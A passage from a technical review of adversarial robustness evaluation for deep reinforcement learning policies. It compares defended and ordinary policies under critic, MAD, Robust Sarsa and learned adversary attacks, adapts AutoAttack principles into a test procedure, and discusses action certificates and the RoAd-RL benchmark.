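| SA-PPO (sampling) | 3,523 | 1,403 | 40% |
| SA-PPO (convex) | 3,704 | 1,224 | 33% |

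The policy with an unattacked return of 6.1 keeps the largest share of its return under attack, but it falls over almost immediately with or without an attack. On Walker2d, the unattacked returns are negative, so the share can't be interpreted as a fraction of a reward.

The DDPG policies trained under attack on half of their steps are a better example of low robustness, because they had learned their tasks but were no more robust than the ordinary policies. The one for the inverted pendulum earned a perfect 1,000 without an attack but only 39 under Robust Sarsa, compared with 92 for the ordinary policy. On Hopper, its counterpart's lowest return was 41, compared with 606 for the ordinary policy. These figures come from the paper's full results, because its summary table repeats the ordinary policies' unattacked returns for the adversarially trained ones.

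A policy trained under attack can even perform better under attack than without it. The DDPG policy for Walker2d that was attacked at every training step scored 462 with accurate observations and 809 under the critic attack, a gap of about three standard errors. This may be because it had rarely seen accurate observations during training.

*On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) shows a milder form of the problem. The paper compares ordinary PPO with ARPO, which trains a policy against an approximation of the strongest adversary. The tests used noise, the critic attack, MAD, Robust Sarsa and two trained adversaries, SA-RL and PA-AD.

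On Ant, ordinary PPO earned 5,381 without an attack and −3,107 under the strongest of the six attacks. ARPO earned 1,709 and 1,648, so it kept 96% of its return. An SA-PPO policy in the same paper kept only 44% of its 5,367, but that left 2,355, well above ARPO's return without an attack. ARPO had learned part of the task, unlike the failed Hopper policies, and it is hard to disturb, but its return is low even when nothing attacks it.

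Li and colleagues attribute this to the strongest adversary lowering the value, during training, of policies that earn a lot but are easy to attack. This can leave a robust, low-earning policy surrounded by worse ones, and small gradient updates can't get from there to a policy that is both robust and high-earning. They show this in a small artificial problem, where about a third of the starting policies end at a poor solution.

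Whether ARPO looks better than ordinary PPO also depends on the attack. On HalfCheetah, PPO has the higher return under the critic attack, 3,281 against ARPO's 1,359. Under MAD, ARPO has the higher return, 1,402 against 918. Under SA-RL, PPO moves backwards and its return is −213, while ARPO's is 1,079.

### Wider comparisons from 2025

The VALT paper has one of the broadest comparisons. Nakanishi and colleagues trained policies for four simulated robots with ten methods, five based on PPO and five on SAC. Each of the 40 policies faced eight attacks, with 20 episodes per attack. Four of the attacks were noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa and a gradient attack through the policy's own critic. The other four were SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries, each trained once with PPO and once with SAC.

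The table below shows how much the choice of attack matters on HalfCheetah in this comparison and in Li and colleagues' comparison, both with ε = 0.15. BARPO, a method from Li and colleagues' paper, trains against a MAD-like adversary instead of the strongest one.

| Source and policy | No attack | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakanishi and colleagues, PPO | 5,917 | 5,674 (noise) | −128 (SA-RL, trained with SAC) |
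| Nakanishi and colleagues, VALT | 6,027 | 5,900 (noise) | 4,647 (own critic) |
| Li and colleagues, PPO | 5,048 | 4,463 (noise) | −213 (SA-RL) |
| Li and colleagues, BARPO | 4,837 | 4,803 (critic) | 3,181 (PA-AD) |

No single attack was strongest against every policy. Among the 20 PPO-based policies that Nakanishi and colleagues tested, the lowest return came from five different attacks:

| Attack | Policies on which it left the lowest return |
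|---|---|
| SA-RL, trained with PPO | 8 |
| PA-AD, trained with SAC | 5 |
| SA-RL, trained with SAC | 4 |
| Robust Sarsa | 2 |
| PA-AD, trained with PPO | 1 |

MAD, noise and the attack through the policy's own critic were never the strongest attacks in this group. Against the 20 SAC-based policies, whose critics estimate Q-values, the critic attack was strongest seven times, each time against a policy with some defence. The SAC policies therefore faced a more effective set of attacks than the PPO policies, which matters when comparing the two groups.

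The algorithm used to train an adversary can matter as much as the type of attack, and the label "SA-RL" does not specify which algorithm was used. When Nakanishi and colleagues used SA-RL to attack an SA-PPO policy for Walker2d, the policy's return was 4,101 against an adversary trained with PPO and 293 against one trained with SAC. For the ordinary PPO policy on Hopper, PPO produced the stronger adversary, leaving a return of 871 compared with 2,828 for SAC.

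SA-PPO and ordinary PPO also swap order on Walker2d, but the gap between their lowest returns is too small to establish a reversal. Under Robust Sarsa, SA-PPO has a return of 4,097 and PPO has 2,140. In the column of lowest returns, SA-PPO has 281 and PPO has 540. The standard deviations there are 898 and 1,203 over 20 episodes, so the gap of 259 is less than one standard error of the difference.

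The large spread around a low average suggests that a few episodes determine the result. The SA-PPO figures are consistent with 19 episodes ending early with returns of about 75 and one running normally to about 4,200. If one more episode had run normally, the average would have risen by about 200, removing most of the gap. SA-PPO's large lead has disappeared, but we can't tell which policy is now ahead.

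Two defended SAC policies on HalfCheetah show a clearer reversal. One was trained with the same kind of smoothness penalty as SA-PPO, and the other was trained alongside a PPO adversary. Under Robust Sarsa, the adversary-trained policy has a much higher return, 5,836 against 3,183. Under the attack through each policy's own critic, its return is lower, 1,823 against 2,601, a gap of almost four standard errors. The two policies' lowest returns over all eight attacks are too close to rank.

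Li and colleagues averaged over 50 episodes and, for each method, reported the median of 17 trained policies. Their results for SA-PPO and BARPO on Walker2d split the six attacks into two groups:

| Attack | SA-PPO | BARPO |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4,907 | 4,718 |
| Critic | 5,029 | 4,727 |
| MAD | 4,833 | 4,750 |
| Robust Sarsa | 2,775 | 4,646 |
| SA-RL | 3,356 | 4,285 |
| PA-AD | 997 | 2,699 |

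On this task, SA-PPO does better than BARPO under the three weak attacks and worse under the three strong ones, and every gap exceeds three standard errors. The strong attacks deserve more weight in a comparison of worst-case returns.

Different attacks don't always rank policies in the same order. On Hopper, SA-PPO has a slightly higher return than BARPO under Robust Sarsa (1,407 against 1,340) but a much lower one under PA-AD (1,286 against 1,908). Li and colleagues compare each policy's lowest return and report a 4% improvement for BARPO, from 1,286 to 1,340. That improvement is only 1.3 standard errors, and it compares SA-PPO under PA-AD with BARPO under Robust Sarsa.

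Two papers can also disagree about the same method. Both comparisons include WocaR-PPO, which trains a policy with the help of an estimated worst-case value, and both use the same budgets. These are its lowest returns:

| Task | Nakanishi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,566 | 2,270 |
| Hopper | 1,575 | 1,171 |
| Walker2d | 3,791 | 1,064 |
| Ant | −637 | 1,830 |

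On Ant, part of the difference may come from the larger set of attackers in the VALT paper. The return of −637 comes from PA-AD trained with SAC, and without the two SAC-trained adversaries the lowest return would be 896. A larger set of attackers can't explain the difference on Walker2d, where the paper with fewer attackers found the much lower return. Each group also trained its own policies, which earned 5,501 and 4,069 on Ant before any attack. Separating the effect of training from that of the attackers would require running both sets of attackers on both sets of policies.

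## Which attacks and checks should a robustness figure rest on?

A good robustness test runs several different attacks on a policy, checks each one for signs of failure and reports the lowest average return. That return is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, and a lower bound requires a proof. Image classification has had a widely used test of this kind since 2020, but reinforcement learning doesn't yet have one.

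### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks on classifiers into a single test called AutoAttack. Two are improved versions of PGD with different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The settings are the same for every classifier, so a tester can't weaken the attacks by tuning them badly.

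Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10%.

Croce and Hein trace many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. Their Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole box, whereas steps of ε/K may never reach its edge. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point so far.

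The cross-entropy loss fails when a network is so confident that the gradient rounds to zero. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, dividing the outputs by a constant made PGD far more effective without changing any of the classifier's decisions. A DQN with large Q-values can have the same problem. If the best Q-value exceeds all the others by more than about 104, the other actions' probabilities round to zero in single precision, and the attack never leaves the true state.

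Croce and Hein propose a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs:

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the output for the original label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest outputs. For a DQN, the outputs are Q-values and y is the original action. The loss is positive only if the action has changed, whereas no single cross-entropy threshold shows this. But it needs at least three actions, so it can't be used on cart-pole.

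AutoAttack is still the standard tool for RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. RobustBench therefore also lists each classifier's lowest known accuracy, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

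The amount of computation needed is a continuing concern. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) mentions Minimum-Margin Attack as an alternative that needs much less. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested only a quarter of the images and left out FAB. These shortcuts gave accuracies about 0.5% above those on RobustBench. *Auto-ART* (2026) instead adds checks, screening classifiers for gradient masking before the main attacks and testing them under several norms.

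AutoAttack can't test a policy's return without changes, because it only tries to change a label.

### A test procedure for policies

The following procedure applies the same principles to a policy:

1. **Fix the budget and its units.** Choose several values of ε and one set of standard deviations before running any attack. Zhang and colleagues use the ordinary DDPG policy's standard deviations for SA-DDPG too. If each policy had its own, a robot that sways more would face larger physical errors at the same ε.
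2. **Add random noise.** A gradient attack should do more harm than noise. Moving every coordinate by exactly ε, up or down at random, is a stricter comparison than drawing uniformly from the box, because the perturbations are about 1.7 times as long.
3. **Vary the loss, the number of steps and the number of starts separately.** If all three change at once, the tester can't tell which one made the attack stronger.
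4. **Train a new critic on the frozen policy.** The critic from the policy's own training can make a defended policy look too robust.
5. **Train a learned adversary.** State-by-state attacks can miss harm that takes several steps to set up. It is worth training adversaries with both PPO and SAC, because either may turn out much stronger.
6. **Take the lowest mean return for each policy.** The strongest attacker may differ between policies. If every policy faced only the attacker that works best on ordinary PPO, a defended policy's own weaknesses could go unnoticed.

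### Signs of a failed attack

The clearest sign that a gradient attack has failed is that random noise harms the policy more, as it did when the critic attack was tested against the sampling version of SA-PPO on Hopper.

The tester should then check whether the attack loss increased during the search. If it didn't, the search failed, perhaps because of a zero gradient, gradient masking or a sign error in the code. Random starts, larger steps or perturbations computed on another policy may help. If the loss increased but the return stayed high, the attack is probably maximising the wrong quantity, so the tester should next try a new critic or a learned adversary.

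A second sign is that the return doesn't fall as ε grows. The worst-case return can't rise with ε, because a larger box contains every perturbation in the smaller one. If the measured return rises by more than sampling error, the attack at the larger budget missed more damaging perturbations that the attack at the smaller budget found.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), which introduced the RADIAL training method, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues found that returns rose under attack in several experiments. On Freeway, the RADIAL-DQN policy scored 33.2 without an attack, 33.35 at ε = 1/255 and 33.4 at 3/255. These differences are within sampling error, but the researchers note that an attack can raise returns because PGD only tries to change the action, and the new action may be better. A tester can include the attackers from smaller budgets among the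 candidates at each larger budget, so that the lowest return can't rise with ε except through sampling error.

A return that stays flat as ε grows can also mean that the policy ignores its observations. When Oikarinen and colleagues made one of RADIAL's training requirements too strict, the policy scored 896 on BankHeist and 4,870 on RoadRunner at every budget from 0 to 5/255. They believe training had collapsed to a simple, low-reward policy. A tester can check for this by replacing the observations with unrelated ones. If the return stays the same, the flat result does not come from a weak attack. If the return drops, the attack should also lower it once ε is large enough to allow those observations.

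The third sign is that the return is still falling at the largest number of steps or starts tried. If 10, 20 and 40 steps give returns of 1,500, 1,200 and 1,000, the search has not converged, and 80 steps might lower the return further. The tester should keep doubling the number until the change in return is within sampling error.

An attack that stops improving with more iterations may not have reached its limit. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes. At every step size, the loss levelled off below the value Auto-PGD reached. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. The tester should therefore change the step size and the loss function before treating a plateau as the limit.

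### Equal effort and the cost of a test

A test of 50 episodes with 1,000 steps each, using ten iterations from each of five starts, needs

50 × 1,000 × 10 × 5 = 2,500,000

gradient passes through the policy. Testing five attack losses at four budgets would take 50 million gradient passes per policy, before training any critics or learned adversaries.

AutoAttack is much more thorough on each input. For a CIFAR-10 image, its full set of gradient attacks totals 1,900 iterations, and Square Attack uses up to 5,000 queries. Running the gradient attacks at each of the 50,000 steps would take 95 million iterations. It takes less computation to try many attackers on ten episodes each, at 500,000 gradient passes per attacker with the settings above, and then run only the strongest few on all 50 episodes.

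Every policy should get the same number of attack settings and the same computation per step. Equal total computation would be a poor rule because a robot that falls early has shorter episodes, so its test takes less computation even if the attacker searches just as thoroughly at each step. If the robot always falls after 92 steps, for example, the basic test takes only 230,000 gradient passes.

Unequal tuning can make two equally robust policies look different. Suppose attackers' settings are chosen at random, and the true returns under attack are normally distributed with a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 300 for both policies. On average, the strongest of ten attackers would reduce the return to about 1,540, and the strongest of 100 would reduce it to about 1,250. If the defended policy faced ten attackers and the ordinary one faced 100, the defence would appear to add nearly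 300 points.

After choosing the strongest attacker, the tester should run it on fresh episodes and report only the average from those episodes, to remove selection bias. If that average is higher than another attacker's original average, switching to the other attacker and reporting its original average would bring the bias back.

### Action certificates

For a DQN that takes action a* in state s, an action certificate has to prove that a* keeps the highest Q-value for every ŝ in B(s). Zhang and colleagues use a convex relaxation of the network to compute a number u_a for each other action a such that

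Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ≤ u_a for every ŝ in B(s).

If every u_a is negative, the action can't change. A positive u_a leaves the question open, because the true maximum may be lower.

The simplest relaxation, interval bound propagation, passes a range of values through each layer of the network instead of a single number. It is fast but ignores how the outputs vary together. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 2 + x and 1.7 + x, and the attacker can set x anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3. The separate ranges, 1.7 to 2.3 and 1.4 to 2.0, overlap, so comparing them can't certify the first action, although it is always better by 0.3. A method that bounds the difference directly would certify it. Zhang and colleagues use a tighter relaxation that takes a few times as long as running the network.

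A certificate covers only perturbations up to the ε it was computed for. In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, the SA-DQN policy for Pong had every action certified at ε = 1/255, but a PGD attack at ε = 5/255 reduced its score from 21 to −19.75.

If every action in an episode is certified and the environment is deterministic, the return is certified too. The attacker can't change the first action, so the next state is the same as without an attack, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. Zhang and colleagues could therefore certify the return of their SA-DQN policy on Pong for the starting conditions they tested. A different start might lead to states where some actions aren't certified.

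For DDPG and PPO, the relaxation instead gives an upper limit on how far the action, or its mean, can move. Bounding the return would also require bounding how a slightly different action changes all later states and rewards, which Zhang and colleagues consider hard in all but the simplest environments.

### Why certifying the return is harder

A single uncertified action can change the rest of an episode. If an episode contains n uncertified states and each allows m possible actions, a proof may have to check up to m^n trajectories. (Zhang and colleagues print this as n^m, which appears to be a slip.)

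In an illustrative episode of 1,000 decisions, SA-DQN's certification rates of 98.4% on BankHeist and 47.5% on RoadRunner would leave 16 and 525 states uncertified, respectively. If two actions were possible in each of those states, there would be at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 trajectories for BankHeist, which a computer could check, but about 10¹⁵⁸ for RoadRunner. The new trajectories might also pass through more uncertified states than the original one.

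Oikarinen and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on each action's Q-value within B(s) and rule out any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound. A full search then follows every remaining action. The lowest return it finds, which they call the absolute worst-case reward, is a true lower bound on the worst-case return if both the policy and the environment are deterministic.

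### The greedy worst-case reward

To avoid the exponential search, Oikarinen and colleagues propose the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, the method uses the same bounds to find the possible actions, then takes the one with the lowest Q-value in the true state. It follows only this trajectory and adds up the rewards, so the computation grows linearly with episode length.

The greedy figure is not a certificate, because it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case return. It can be too high because the action with the lowest Q-value now may not lead to the lowest return later. In the earlier example with actions A and B, the greedy method takes B and ends with 6, although the worst-case return is 0. The figure can also be too low, because loose bounds may include an action that no real perturbation can cause.

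Oikarinen and colleagues compared the greedy method with the full search on the first 80 steps of Freeway, with 20 episodes at each of five budgets. The two methods agreed in 97 of the 100 episodes. In the other three, which were spread over two of the budgets, the greedy figure was too high. This is encouraging, but the test was small and covered only one game.

The greedy figure is most useful when it disagrees with an attack. These results are for ε = 1/255:

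| Policy | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | Greedy worst case | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,197 | 97.6% |
| BankHeist, ordinary A3C | 1,109 | 1,103 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Pong, ordinary A3C | 21 | 21 | −21 | 0% |
| Pong, RADIAL-A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | 75.5% |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 60.2% |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 99.4% |

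PGD alone would suggest that all six policies are robust, but for the two ordinary A3C policies and SA-DQN on RoadRunner, the greedy worst case is close to the lowest possible score. Either PGD missed harmful perturbations, or the bounds allowed actions that an attacker can't cause. A targeted attack could help to show which by trying to force the actions that the greedy method chose. If it succeeds, the policy is fragile. A failure would be inconclusive, because the targeted search may have missed a perturbation too.

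### What RoAd-RL standardises

The RoAd-RL library from Mohan and colleagues covers part of this procedure. It provides common interfaces for policies, attacks, defences and metrics, so a tester can swap one attack for another without rewriting the experiment. It also fixes the random seeds and runs every attack at the same budgets. In the 2026 benchmark, each combination of policy, attack and defence ran for 120 episodes at each of five budgets.

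The main score is an average over budgets, so it can hide a sudden failure. A policy that kept its full return up to ε = 0.025 and lost all of it at 0.05 would still score 0.75.

The benchmark's three attacks are FGSM, ten-step PGD and JSMA, which changes only the two most influential coordinates at each iteration. The benchmark has no random-noise comparison, though testers can add one using the library. It also lacks critic attacks, learned adversaries, certificates and selection among several starts.

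Some of its results suggest that the attacks failed. On LunarLander, the PPO policy scores between 1.28 and 1.47 under the three attacks, so they raised its return. Mohan and colleagues warn that this isn't robustness, because the policy was barely better than random to begin with. On the highway task, PPO scores exactly 1.000 under every attack, with or without each of the six defences reported. The policy may hardly use its observations on this task, which a tester could check by replacing them.

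Another weakness of the defence results is that the attack's gradients appear to ignore the defence. RoAd-RL perturbs the observation before passing it through the defence, but the attack's interface receives only the policy. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues that recommends adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account.

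Mohan and colleagues found that averaging the last three observations was the most reliable defence on LunarLander. It raises the SAC policy's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. An adaptive attacker would compute the gradient through the average and choose perturbations that add up over three steps. Until someone runs that attack, the improvement may only show that PGD did not account for the averaging.
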